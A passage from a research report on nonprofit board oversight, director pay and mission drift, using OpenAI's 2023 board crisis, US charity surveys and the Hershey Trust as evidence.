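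WilmerHale also criticised the directors for not giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns, as Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He also misjudged the employees he worked among, as he had not expected them to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

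Taylor's statement about product safety can be reconciled with the former directors' evidence if the directors were worried about Altman's honesty in general, including about safety reviews, rather than about one dangerous product. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, led to the dismissal, which fits this reading.

But trust and safety are hard to separate at an AI company. Schizer argued that a board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and he was assuming facts they still had to prove. His principle is still sound, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot believe what it is told about safety checks.

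The public has only OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review. OODA Loop's account mentions a report that OpenAI did not publish, while the summary of the New Yorker investigation says that WilmerHale never produced a written report and that six people close to the inquiry thought its design limited transparency. Zilis also complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. But Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. The findings about the board's haste are easier to accept than the confidence in Altman, because witnesses on both sides have since supported those findings under oath.

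In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), board advisers recommended a succession plan and better communication between the board and the chief executive. The old board had lacked both, and it went through two interim chief executives in three days. One adviser also wanted the new directors to declare unequivocal support for Altman. That advice was odd because the board was about to investigate him.

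### Which of the six conditions failed?

The board's clearest problem was poor information. Directors learned of a major launch from social media and doubted what they heard about safety reviews. Paying directors would not have made Altman more forthcoming, and the same money would have done more good if the board had spent it on staff. The roughly $970,000 that OpenAI's related companies paid outside directors in 2024 would have covered a lawyer and at least one technical analyst.

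The board was also short of time, and fees might have helped, since a charity can reasonably expect a director to work a day a week if it pays for that time. OpenAI's estimate of its directors' hours rose from three a week in 2023 to five in 2024, when it paid its outside directors, but both figures are too rough to prove that pay caused the increase.

Between them, the four directors who dismissed Altman knew AI policy, the technology business and AI research, but they lacked experience of removing a powerful chief executive. An experienced lawyer could have supplied much of what they lacked. Fees can attract seasoned directors, but the board's empty seats in 2023 seem to have resulted from disagreement about candidates, and there is no evidence that anyone turned down a seat over money.

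The directors acted more independently than their outside ties might suggest. The three who voted against Altman had no fee to lose, which may have made the decision easier. Payment from the business could have made them less independent.

The board also had a motive to act. Three volunteers confronted one of the most admired executives in the industry, and their own reputations suffered considerably. This is only one case, and they were slow to act, but it counts against the idea that unpaid directors will not confront management because they have nothing at stake.

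The directors' legal rights were never in doubt, but they could not use them effectively in practice. Paying the directors would not have persuaded 700 employees to stay or kept Microsoft from offering them jobs. Better preparation might have helped, such as having a permanent successor ready to start and evidence the directors were willing to show the staff.

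## Why do nonprofit boards often oversee weakly?

Many US charity boards do little checking, and some of the problems on OpenAI's early board are common among them. The usual explanation is that a charity has no owner who profits from watching its managers. Oversight then depends on part-time directors, who get most of their information from those managers and often cannot measure whether the charity is succeeding. The evidence for this comes mainly from small charities, and almost all of it is correlational.

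### Two theories of the board

Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the result. They argue that when decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences, an organisation survives by separating approval and checking from proposing and carrying out. In a charity, managers propose plans and carry them out, while the board approves them and checks the results.

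Fama and Jensen, like Hansmann, think that having no owners protects donors, according to *nobel fever* (2013), a blog post summarising their theory. Under the theory, a board should oversee reasonably well if it is separate from management, and poorly if managers approve their own plans. OpenAI was somewhere in between in the summer of 2023, when employees held three of the six board seats.

Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, expects less from boards because they generally choose their own members and answer to nobody outside. In Glaeser's model, a nonprofit must choose some feature of its work, such as how much a hospital emphasizes research. Customers pay less the further that feature is from what they want. Staff have their own preference and can press for it by lobbying the manager or making the manager's life unpleasant. A company's shareholders can counter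 that pressure by tying the manager's pay to profit. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its staff have more influence.

The model treats the chief executive and the board as a single person, so it leaves out the separation between them that Fama and Jensen rely on. The disagreement is about whether directors act as a separate check in practice.

Glaeser predicts that senior staff who deal directly with the chief executive will gain influence, and that their influence will grow as the organisation gets richer and needs donors less. In 1890, university trustees freely dismissed professors whose views they disliked, even on religious matters unrelated to their teaching. A century later, professors and senior administrators had far more control. Hospitals that donors had supported as charities for the poor became research centres that suited their leading doctors. Art museums changed less, probably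 because their wealth is in paintings they cannot easily sell and they still need donors to buy more.

Glaeser does not think the results of weak oversight are disastrous. Managers almost never loot endowments, and universities and hospitals do their main jobs fairly well. He credits this mostly to competition for customers and donors, and little to boards. The durable nonprofit businesses that Hwang and Lund describe are consistent with this view.

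### How active are boards?

*Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) reported the first nationally representative survey of US charity boards. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, sent questionnaires to chief executives in 2005 and received 5,115 replies, a response rate of 41%. The chief executives rated how actively and how well their boards carried out a range of duties.

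| Duty | Board "very active" | Performance "fair" or "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| Financial oversight | 52% | 18% |
| Setting policy | 52% | 21% |
| Evaluating the chief executive (charities with a paid one) | 54% | 26% |
| Planning for the future | 44% | 30% |
| Monitoring programmes and services | 32% | 29% |
| Monitoring the board's own performance | 17% | 51% |

Only about half the boards were very active in monitoring the finances or the chief executive, though many of the others were somewhat active. Just a third were very active in monitoring programmes, and a quarter were not even somewhat active. This is more worrying, because programmes are the reason a charity exists. And 26% of boards did not evaluate at least every two years whether the organisation was achieving its mission.

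Chief executives, whom boards are supposed to oversee, gave these ratings. Ostrower expected them to flatter their organisations, and if they did, the boards performed worse than the ratings suggest. Chief executives may also see things differently from their boards. *Revisiting Agency and Stewardship Theories* compared the views of chief executives and board chairs at 474 nonprofits and found significant differences, including on how well the board performed.

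Stanford Graduate School of Business' *2015 Survey on Board of Directors of Nonprofit Organizations* found that more than a quarter of directors lacked a deep understanding of their organisation's mission and strategy, and nearly a third were dissatisfied with their board's ability to evaluate performance.

Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) summarises 2024 findings from BoardSource, an organisation that supports and surveys nonprofit boards. Boards rated themselves strongest in oversight and in looking after the mission, but they spent too little time learning about their own responsibilities and the organisation's programmes. Their high marks for oversight are hard to trust, because a board that knows little about the programmes is poorly placed to judge how well it oversees them.

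BoardSource repeated the survey between June and August 2026. BoardSource's *Survey collection* describes the respondents as a non-random convenience sample of chief executives and board chairs. People interested in governance are probably more likely to respond, which would make boards look better than they are.

### How directors get their seats

Weak oversight can begin with the choice of directors. A charity may want directors who can donate, bring in other donors or lend it a respected name, but none of these qualities makes someone good at questioning a chief executive.

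Ostrower found that when charities emphasised fundraising ability in recruiting directors, their boards were more active in fundraising but less active in monitoring programmes and setting policy. When they emphasised friendship with existing directors, their boards were less active in every duty except fundraising, where there was no difference. When they emphasised willingness to give time, their boards were more active in almost every duty. This last finding is one of the more useful ones because a charity can ask candidates about their time before appointing them.

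Many charities have little choice of directors. In Ostrower's survey, 70% said directors were difficult to find, and boards were less active where the difficulty was greater. Recruiting friends also remains a problem, as BoardSource's *Available Briefs* describes a continued reliance on personal and professional networks in its 2023 survey.

Directors may also want something in return for their contributions. *Nonprofit Boards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) theorizes that a charity offers someone a seat only when that person's contribution outweighs the burden of accommodating their own aims. Each new director may therefore add a project to the charity's work.

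Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012), in *Nonprofit boards*, tested this theory on US data and found that nonprofits with larger boards did run more programmes. These nonprofits also tied managers' pay less closely to performance, which might suggest weaker control. But they did better on programme spending and fundraising, and earned less commercial revenue. Ostrower likewise found no sign that large boards were less active. These findings give little support to the common advice to keep boards small, although a charity with many programmes may simply need more directors.

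### Who controls the agenda

Directors depend on managers for information. The chief executive's staff usually set the agenda, write the papers and recommend a course of action. They can steer a board without lying to it, for example by sending a long report two days before the meeting or presenting one serious option alongside two poor ones. A director who does not know the programmes well cannot tell what is missing.

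Chief executives may also use their power to push boards towards fundraising and away from monitoring, and data from New York City nonprofits support this idea. The focus on fundraising suits both the charity, which gets money, and the directors, who feel useful.

A chief executive who also votes on the board has even more influence over it. Among the charities in Ostrower's survey with a paid chief executive, 21% gave that person a vote. Those boards were less active than others in financial oversight and setting policy, and no more active in anything else. This is what Fama and Jensen's theory would predict. Another possible explanation is that dominant chief executives both obtain a vote and discourage scrutiny, in which case removing the vote would change little.

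*Boards, Executive Excess Compensation, and Shared Power* notes that powerful chief executives lead many nonprofits, but that few researchers have tested how this affects performance. A strong chief executive may run a charity very well, but the board may be unable to tell if that changes.

### Results that are hard to measure

A company's directors can compare profits with last year's or with a competitor's. A charity that wants to reduce poverty or improve education may wait years for results and still not know how much it contributed to them.

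Miller (2002), in *The Board as a Monitor of Organizational Activity*, studied twelve nonprofit boards and found that, without clear measures of performance, directors tended to monitor whatever matched their own professional or personal skills and paid less attention to progress towards the mission. An accountant might study the budget closely, for example, while no director checks whether the charity is helping people. Twelve boards are too few to show how common this is, but the finding fits Ostrower's figures, in which boards were much more active on finances than on programmes.

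Glaeser similarly argues that boards have most control over visible matters such as salaries and new buildings, so staff who want to serve their own interests will do so in areas that the board finds hard to measure. A board can therefore be strict about spending while staff change the character of the work.

### No share price and no takeover

A company's directors can learn from a falling share price that something is wrong. If they ignore it, an outsider can buy the shares and replace the directors. Charities have no shares to sell, so their directors get no such warning and face no threat of a takeover. Donors can stop giving but cannot take back past gifts.

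Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, looked for the effects of weak oversight in 8,727 US nonprofits between 1992 and 2001, more than half of them in health and education. They estimated the cash and investments each nonprofit would normally hold relative to its yearly expenses, based on its size, swings in income, access to loans, state and field of work. They called anything above that level an excess endowment.

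Core and colleagues found that nonprofits with excess endowments spent a smaller share of their budgets on programmes and paid their chief executives more. Of the nonprofits that entered the top quarter for excess endowment, 62% were there five years later, compared with 39% in earlier research on companies with excess cash. They concluded that managers were benefiting from money that donors could not reclaim.

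That finding is not strong evidence that rich charities have lax boards. The model explained only about 24% of the variation in endowments, so some of the "excess" may have had good reasons that it missed. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”*, reproduced the finding on pay. But when they changed the model to fit the theory better, the result reversed, and excess endowments went with falling pay and a larger share of spending on programmes.

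### Why directors keep quiet

A director who suspects a problem can find it unpleasant to raise, since the other directors may be friends and all of them may admire the chief executive. Volunteers often join because they believe in the cause, so persistent questions can look like disloyalty to it. If nobody else speaks up, a worried director may assume the others know something reassuring.

Miller found that how directors saw their relationship with the chief executive affected whether and how they monitored. Someone who joins to support a chief executive will probably ask different questions from someone who joins to supervise one. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Problem Boards or Board Problem*, which draws on interviews with directors, managers and consultants, lists rivalries and domination among the most common board problems.

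Ostrower's figures on business dealings give some indirect evidence that embarrassment keeps directors from questioning one another. Among charities spending more than $40 million a year, 45% had bought or rented something from a director or a director's company in the previous two years. Of those charities, 97% had a written conflict-of-interest policy, but other directors had reviewed the deals beforehand at only 66%. Embarrassment may not explain the missing reviews, though, since a large charity may leave small purchases to its staff.

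### Who catches theft?

Theft is easier to define than poor performance. Since 2008, US charities have had to disclose on their tax returns any significant theft or unauthorised use of their assets. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, collected 764 of these reports from 2008 to 2012. They matched each reporting charity with one of similar size, in the same field and year, that had reported no theft, and then compared the two groups on eleven features of governance.

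Of the charities that reported a theft, 52% had an outside audit, compared with 67% of the others. When Harris and colleagues considered all eleven features together, audits were still associated with less theft, as were government grants, public debt and keeping management in-house. A written conflict-of-interest policy and a board that received the tax return before filing were also associated with less theft, but more weakly.

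Harris and colleagues put the reduction at 38% for grants and for debt, and about 35% for audits and in-house management. These percentages appear to be raw regression coefficients, which convert to roughly 30% lower odds in each case. That is still a sizeable difference.

The share of independent directors had no clear link with theft once the study's model included the other features. Independent directors have less reason to hide a problem, but they may still lack the time or skill to find one. Lenders and government grantors have their own reasons to check, and often a contractual right to demand documents. Well-run charities may also find it easier to borrow and win grants, so the study does not prove that outside scrutiny prevented theft.

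### What carries over to an AI company

The survey percentages are a poor guide to OpenAI. In Ostrower's sample, 38% of charities spent less than $100,000 a year and only 2% spent more than $40 million. Boards of larger charities were generally more active in financial oversight, so the averages probably understate how active a large charity's board is. These surveys also can't show that a lack of pay causes weak oversight, since only 2% of the charities paid their directors.

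The research on theft is also of limited use, because theft is a serious threat to small charities but not the main worry about OpenAI.

Fundraising should distract OpenAI's directors less than it distracts most boards, because the OpenAI Foundation already holds stock worth far more than it gives away. But donors can be useful monitors. Core and colleagues point out that large donors often sit on charity boards and have a stake in whether the charity does its job. A foundation that no longer needs donations loses much of that scrutiny, and under Glaeser's theory, its insiders would gain influence as a result.

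Success is harder to measure at OpenAI than at most charities. A hospital can count its patients and compare their survival rates with those elsewhere, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a company is making AGI benefit all of humanity. If Miller's finding holds, directors with business backgrounds will pay most attention to the business, even when their legal duty is to the mission. This is a good reason to have AI safety researchers such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano on the board, although the other directors may then leave safety to them.

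Directors of AI developers, like those of other nonprofits, depend on managers for information. Helen Toner, for example, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The gap in knowledge between directors and managers is probably wider than at an ordinary charity, because the work is highly technical and changes quickly. Directors can't judge a model's safety by visiting the office, the way a food bank's director can check its stock by visiting the warehouse.

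Nonprofits have no share price, but OpenAI Group has investors and a valuation, so its directors do receive a signal from the market. That valuation reflects expected profits, so it might well rise if the company shortened its safety tests and brought in more revenue. Investors can help a board notice waste or a failing product, but they have little reason to warn the board that the company is neglecting its mission for profit.

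Competition may also work differently for a nonprofit-controlled AI developer than for a hospital. In Glaeser's account, competition keeps nonprofits reasonably honest because they have to satisfy the people who use them. A hospital's patients are also the people it exists to help, so pleasing them usually serves its mission. But OpenAI's customers are only some of the people its products could affect. Competition gives the company a reason to make a useful product quickly, which can conflict with protecting everyone else.

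The events of November 2023 at OpenAI closely resemble what Glaeser's theory describes, since skilled staff overruled the board that legally controlled their organisation. But many OpenAI employees had a financial stake to protect, while professors and doctors at a nonprofit cannot own shares in it and so use their influence to get other things, such as more time for research. A board that wants to slow down an AI company may therefore face more resistance from staff than a university's trustees would.

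OpenAI's outside directors dismissed a celebrated chief executive despite social pressure, so boards with these weaknesses can still act. *Boards as an Accountability Mechanism* accepts that concerns about nonprofit boards are justified, but observes that nobody has proposed a better alternative. State enforcement is too limited to replace board oversight.

The findings on theft suggest that an AI developer could help its board by giving an outside body a contractual right to see the company's safety evidence, much as lenders and grantors can demand a charity's accounts. That body would need its own reason to read the evidence closely, and it should not depend on the company's profits.

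## Does paying directors make them monitor better?

Paid directors attend more of their meetings, but there is little evidence that they monitor managers more closely. Unusually high fees may even make them slower to dismiss a failing chief executive. Most of the research compares organisations that pay with others that don't, or asks managers for their opinions, so it is hard to tell what effect fees have. Some of the best evidence also comes from listed companies, which rarely have volunteer directors.

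### What a fee might change

The simplest argument for paying directors is that it lets them spend more time on the work. A fee makes up for the income a director loses by giving up two days of consulting to read safety reports. Pay also lets people serve who could not afford to work for nothing, and a chair can more easily complain to a paid director about unread papers. Wheaton (2019), in *Payment for university governors?*, lists better recruitment, more diverse boards and more effective governance as the possible benefits for British universities, few of which pay their governors.

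A wider pool of candidates helps only if boards choose different kinds of people from it. *Foundation Trustee Fees* (Ahn, Eisenberg and Khamvongsa, 2003), a study of US grant-making foundations, argued that foundations struggled to recruit because they wanted people like their existing trustees. They had repeatedly turned down candidates who seemed too probing or might not be loyal, and paying a fee would not change that preference.

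Pay also gives directors a reason to keep their seats, so its effect on monitoring depends on who can remove them. A fee encourages a director to look for fraud if shareholders can vote out directors who miss it, but to keep quiet if the chief executive influences who stays on the board. In many charities the other directors decide who stays, so a director who wants to keep the fee has to stay on good terms with them.

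Unpaid directors also have reasons to monitor management, as the three who voted to dismiss Sam Altman showed. But concern for their reputation can also discourage scrutiny, because a public fight with a popular chief executive may damage a director more than a problem nobody notices. A volunteer who loses interest can also neglect the work for years without losing any income.

### Better attendance

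The clearest evidence in favour of pay is about attendance. Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Do directors perform for pay?*, studied directors of US listed companies from 1996 to 2003. Many companies paid outside directors a fee for each board meeting they attended, on average about $1,000, a small sum for most of them. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fee was higher, even after adjusting for other differences between the companies.

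Adams and Ferreira found the same pattern in a second study, *Regulatory Pressure and Bank Directors' Incentives to Attend Board Meetings* (2008), which covered 35 large US bank holding companies from 1986 to 1999. They estimated that raising the fee by $1,000 a meeting could roughly halve a director's chance of being named for poor attendance. US companies must name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings they were supposed to attend.

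Nonprofits show a similar but smaller difference. In Ostrower's 2005 survey of US charities, average attendance was 77% on boards that paid no members and 88% on boards that paid every member. Paid boards still had higher attendance after she accounted for other differences between the charities.

Better attendance helps because a director who misses meetings can't oversee much. But a director can attend every meeting and still approve everything managers propose. Better attendance would also have done little for OpenAI's board before November 2023, because its main weakness was poor information.

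### Little sign of closer scrutiny

Ostrower also found that paid boards were no more active than unpaid boards in overseeing finances, monitoring programmes or evaluating the chief executive, and no more likely to check regularly whether the charity was achieving its goals. Paid boards had fewer members with expertise in management, law or accounting and were no more ethnically diverse, which weakens the argument that pay improves recruitment.

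This is the most relevant evidence on charities, but it is not conclusive. Even among charities that spent more than $40 million a year, only 10% paid directors, so the comparison includes few charities that paid. A charity may also start paying because it can't find good volunteers, and its board might have been even weaker without the fees. About half of the charities that paid said it would be at least somewhat difficult to stop paying.

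English housing associations, which are nonprofit landlords, should offer a better test because they have been free to pay board members only since 2003, so a researcher could compare the same associations before and after they began paying. The available evidence is much weaker. The Welsh Government's *Governance literature review* (2013) describes a survey of 106 associations that paid, conducted by their trade body, the National Housing Federation. Of these, 69% thought payment had improved recruitment, 60% thought it had made board members more committed, and 55% thought it had improved the board's performance.

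The federation did not ask how the associations had measured any of this. According to the review, the associations had also made a business case for paying, so they had a reason to call it a success. The recruiters who wrote the review add that, in their experience with housing associations, pay attracts more and better applicants. Their testimony is useful, although recruiters may benefit when organisations hire more formally.

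Doubts that pay improves boards are no better supported. An article published by the Scottish Community Alliance (2019) cites an English housing regulator, Julian Ashby, as having said that board pay and effectiveness were unrelated, but it gives no data. A writer in WHQ, a Welsh housing magazine, concluded that there was little evidence for either position, which still seems fair.

Foundations can pay trustees a lot for little work. Ahn and colleagues examined tax returns, mostly for 1998, from 176 of the largest US foundations and 62 smaller ones. These foundations spent $44.9 million on trustees' fees, including $13.8 million for banks that acted as trustees. Fourteen of the large foundations paid individual trustees more than $100,000 each. One smaller foundation paid each of its three board members $81,234 for two to six hours a week, or about $260 to $780 an hour.

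Ahn and colleagues concluded that most trustees spent little time on the work and proposed limiting their pay to $8,000 a year, based on a month's work at an annual salary of $96,000. They also listed respected foundations that paid trustees nothing, including Hewlett and Packard. However, they did not measure how well any board performed, so they could not show that unpaid trustees did better. Their sample was also unrepresentative. 64% of the large foundations they studied paid trustees, whereas The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *20% of Grant Makers Pay Trustee Fees, Study Finds* (2014) put the share among grant makers generally at about one in five.

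### Small fees and the sense of duty

Paying people to do something can weaken their other reasons for doing it, an effect economists call motivation crowding-out. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents of a Swiss area whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site nearby. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the researchers added an offer of compensation. One explanation is that people who had seen acceptance as a civic duty began to see it as a bad deal.

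A small payment can lead to worse performance than no payment, while a larger one can improve it. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave Israeli students 50 test questions. Students with no payment per answer got about 28 right, those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23, and those who earned a full shekel got more than 34.

Some evidence points to the same pattern on boards. Credit Union Watch (2017), a blog, summarises a study of Australian credit unions, most of which had moved from volunteer to paid boards. The study concluded that credit unions should pay directors enough to matter or pay them nothing. If this also holds in the United States, many credit unions there may be paying too little for the fee to help. Fullbrook, in *Should Credit Unions Pay Their Directors?*, reports average pay of only $4,245 among directors who received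 any, and says that money was never their main motive.

The studies of tests and waste sites involved settings very different from a boardroom. Adams and Ferreira found that even small meeting fees improved directors' attendance, which counts against a strong crowding-out effect. But those directors served listed companies and had little volunteer motivation to lose. The writer in WHQ also sensibly objects that nobody thinks a charity's staff lack commitment because they earn a salary. Crowding-out is a good reason to avoid token fees, but a weak reason not to pay directors properly for a demanding job.

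### Large fees and the chief executive

Very high fees create the opposite problem, because the director may have too much to lose. Chen, Goergen and colleagues (2019), in *CEO and director compensation, CEO turnover and institutional investors*, tested this on UK listed companies. They first estimated what directors and chief executives would normally earn, given factors such as company size and performance. They then looked for companies where both earned more than expected, which might mean they were doing each other favours.

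Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after poor share returns. Chen and colleagues found that this link was weaker where directors received more of this unexplained pay. Dah and Frye (2017), in *Is board compensation excessive?*, similarly found that decisions to replace chief executives depended less on performance at companies that overpaid their directors. These companies paid each director, on average, over $60,000 more than predicted.

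These results do not prove that high pay made directors loyal to the chief executive. A dominant chief executive might secure generous fees for the board and also be hard to remove for other reasons. The studies also measure pay relative to what is typical for the type of company, so they don't identify a dollar amount at which a fee becomes harmful.

In the UK study, the link between high directors' pay and lenient treatment of the chief executive was weaker where investment institutions owned more of the company. These investors can object to high fees or vote against directors. A charity has no shareholders to do this, so it may need a firm limit on fees more than a listed company does.

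### What the law does with pay

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects a nonprofit's volunteers, including its directors, from personal liability for harm they cause through ordinary carelessness in their role. It doesn't cover gross negligence, recklessness or flagrant indifference to other people's safety, and the nonprofit can still sue its own volunteers. A director who takes a fee loses this protection, since the Act allows volunteers to receive only their expenses and up to $500 a year in other benefits.

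California gives similar protection to directors who serve a charity without pay, if the charity has liability insurance. The protection does not cover self-dealing or cases that the state's attorney general brings.

These rules encourage people to volunteer, but they can weaken the motive to look for problems. An unpaid director has no fee to lose and less reason to fear a lawsuit. It may also be safer not to ask questions, because a director who ignores a clear warning about a dangerous product could be reckless, while one who never requested the test results may only have been careless. The duty of care still requires directors to stay informed, but those who breach it through carelessness face less personal risk.

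The practical effect is probably modest, because few people have the right to sue a charity's directors for poor oversight, and insurance often covers paid directors as well. A greater threat of liability also doesn't reliably make directors more diligent. US bank directors face tougher regulators and probably more legal risk than directors elsewhere. Yet Adams and Ferreira found that companies reported attendance problems for 9.4% of bank directors in an average year, compared with 3.1% in their sample of mainly non-financial companies. The comparison is rough because the bank data came from an earlier period and bank directors seem to have earned less.

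California also requires that no more than 49% of a charity's directors be people whom the charity has paid for services in the past year, such as employees and contractors, or their close relatives. Reasonable fees for serving as a director do not count, so a board made up entirely of paid outside directors would comply.

This rule is for charities incorporated in California, and OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware. The rule also would not have covered the employees on OpenAI's board in 2023, because related companies paid their salaries and the rule, as worded, applies only to payments by the charity itself.

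Federal tax law allows a charity to pay directors a "reasonable" amount, which Nonprofit Quarterly describes as roughly what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar services. Someone with influence over a charity who receives more can owe a tax of 25% of the excess, rising to 200% if they do not correct the overpayment. Ahn and colleagues found that the Internal Revenue Service rarely used these penalties in the first years after Congress introduced them in 1996.

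The test rules out only fees far above the usual rate. A wealthy charity that compares itself with large companies can justify a large fee. In Adams and Ferreira's main sample, for example, directors' annual retainer and share awards averaged $86,028 in 2003 dollars. That is about $147,000 in 2024 prices, slightly more than OpenAI's best-paid outside directors received that year. A legal fee can therefore be large enough to affect a director's independence.

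### The Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust Company in Pennsylvania is a useful comparison because its well-paid directors manage a charity's money and, through it, control a large business. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey founded it in the early 1900s, and it manages the endowment of a school for children from poor families. In 2016 it had about $12 billion, including a 30% stake in the Hershey Company that carried 81% of the votes (DuVall, 2016, *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*). The same people governed the trust company and the school, and some also had paid seats on the boards of related businesses.

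These extra seats could pay well. According to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*, LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general, had reportedly received about $500,000 a year from three related boards. Pennsylvania's attorney general investigated the trust over alleged excessive pay and its purchase of a golf course with the school's money.

The investigation ended in 2013 with a settlement that imposed no penalties. The settlement set a base fee of $30,000 a year, plus $10,000 for the chair, $5,000 for leading a committee and $4,500 for attending in person a board meeting of more than four hours. It also allowed no more than three of the trust's directors to sit on the chocolate company's board, and only one on the board of Hershey's resorts business.

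In May 2016 the attorney general's office asked three long-serving directors to resign and told the trust to reduce pay in line with the 2013 settlement, because it doubted that the trust had kept to the terms, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016). Two investigations had already cleared the trust's directors, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*.

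The two sides reached a new agreement that July. Five of the ten directors had to leave by the end of 2017, and nobody could serve for more than ten years. FOX43 (2016) reported that the trust had to give the attorney general's office 30 days' notice before electing a director, provide the candidate's résumé, and disclose any ties to existing directors. The agreement set directors' pay at $110,000 a year, with limited increases for the cost of living. JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement* adds that it required performance evaluations and limited directors' seats on related boards.

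The new fee was not obviously stricter than the old one. Under the 2013 terms, an ordinary director would have had to attend about 18 long meetings in a year to earn $110,000. A flat fee removes any temptation to hold extra meetings for the money. But the term limits and the outside check on new members were probably the more important changes in 2016, because they made it harder for a small group to keep well-paid positions among themselves.

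The Hershey case counts against the idea that a generous fee is enough to make directors careful. There had also been an agreement on self-dealing in 2003, and critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016) said questionable spending continued after both earlier deals. But the case does not show that high pay causes poor oversight. Many of the accusations were about spending and conflicts of interest, and the settlements did not prove them. The lack of any owner to object may have allowed both the high fees and the questionable spending.

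### What pay can and cannot fix

A fee is most useful when the main problem is that directors lack time, and when the charity says how much time it expects. Wheaton reports that directors of NHS foundation trusts, which run many English hospitals, earned about £13,000 a year for five days a month. This pay is well below what such people usually charge, so the job still involves some public service. Five days a month is nearly twice the time OpenAI estimated for its outside directors in 2024. The governance code for English housing associations goes further by requiring boards to link payments to specific duties, review each member's performance and publish the amounts by name.

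Letting directors refuse the fee can preserve some volunteer service, but perhaps not for long. Wheaton reports that at RMIT, an Australian university, the number of council members who received little or no pay fell from ten to two between 2016 and 2017.

Paying directors does little to improve poor information, stop boards from recruiting their friends, or make staff accept a decision. For an AI developer, the fee should not rise with the company's value, and directors should not be able to add to it by taking seats on related boards, as some did at Hershey. A single fixed term, with the fee guaranteed until it ends, would give directors less reason to keep quiet, because nobody could reward them with reappointment.

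## What happens to a charity's mission when it runs a large business?

A charity that depends on a business tends to move gradually towards whatever the business can sell. Nonprofit hospitals in the United States favour profitable services more than public hospitals do, though less than for-profit ones. OpenAI has become more commercial since 2019, and its need for capital explains much, but not all, of that change.

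### How to recognise mission drift

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual shift away from its stated purpose, often towards what brings in money. People sometimes use the term for any change they dislike, so it helps to look for specific signs. The organisation may reword its purpose, spend its money differently, serve different people or reward its managers for different results. For example, a hospital founded to treat the poor has drifted if it spends more and more on private rooms for wealthy patients and pays its executives according to revenue, even if its stated purpose stays the same.

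Some of these changes are good strategy. A hospital might open a profitable heart unit to pay for a psychiatric ward that loses money. The plan has worked if the ward grows, but the hospital has drifted from its mission if the ward closes and the profits pay for a second heart unit. Nobody can tell in the first year which will happen, so the board should write down at the start what the new money is for and what result would make it change course. Otherwise managers can later describe almost any outcome as what they planned.

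Mission drift is easier to see in some organisations than in others. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) distinguish two kinds of hybrid, or organisation that combines a charity with a business. A differentiated hybrid earns money through one activity and serves its mission through another, like a museum with a gift shop. An integrated hybrid does both through a single activity (Wolf and Mair, 2019), like a lender that makes small loans to poor borrowers.

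A museum's board can compare the shop's budget with the galleries'. This is harder for the board of a charitable lender, because every loan looks like both a sale and a good deed, even as the lender shifts toward less poor borrowers. OpenAI largely describes itself as an integrated hybrid, meaning that its business activity is also its charitable work. In its tax return for 2024, it listed the free release of its o1-mini model among the charity's accomplishments, alongside safety research. If a product launch counts as charitable work, a growing business will always seem to be fulfilling the mission.

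### How a business changes the charity

Managers pay most attention to whoever provides most of the money. A charity that depends on one large customer or contract, as Mozilla depends on payments from search engines, will hesitate to offend whoever pays it. The economist Burton Weisbrod argued in "The Pitfalls of Profits" (2004) that charities should get out of commercial ventures because pursuing revenue pulls them away from their missions.

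A growing business also needs people who know how to sell, and they usually judge success by sales and user numbers because progress on the mission is hard to measure. Ebrahim and colleagues say a central problem in governing a hybrid organization is that it must account for both its mission and its commercial performance, along with answering to several groups that want different things.

Investors can use contract terms to put pressure on a charity's board. According to Ebrahim in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit business. The charity's board could still legally refuse, but the business would then have owed its investors billions of dollars.

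The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe another mechanism, which they call amoral drift. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company's shares and plans to raise profits by polluting. Each small shareholder may prefer a clean company but knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so each accepts the money. Directors who want to keep control then pollute first, so that the bidder has nothing to gain.

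OpenAI's charity can block such a takeover because it chooses the company's directors. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both companies limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave a share of future profits to staff and big technology suppliers, whom they could not easily replace. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push both companies towards profit. Sam Altman's return in November 2023 fits this account well.

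A board can resist some of this pressure. Pache, Battilana and Spencer found that hybrids benefit from rules that keep the board's make-up stable and guarantee seats for people committed to each goal. OpenAI's charity had no such protection in 2023, when it lost two directors with a strong interest in AI safety within days of dismissing Altman.

### The evidence from hospitals

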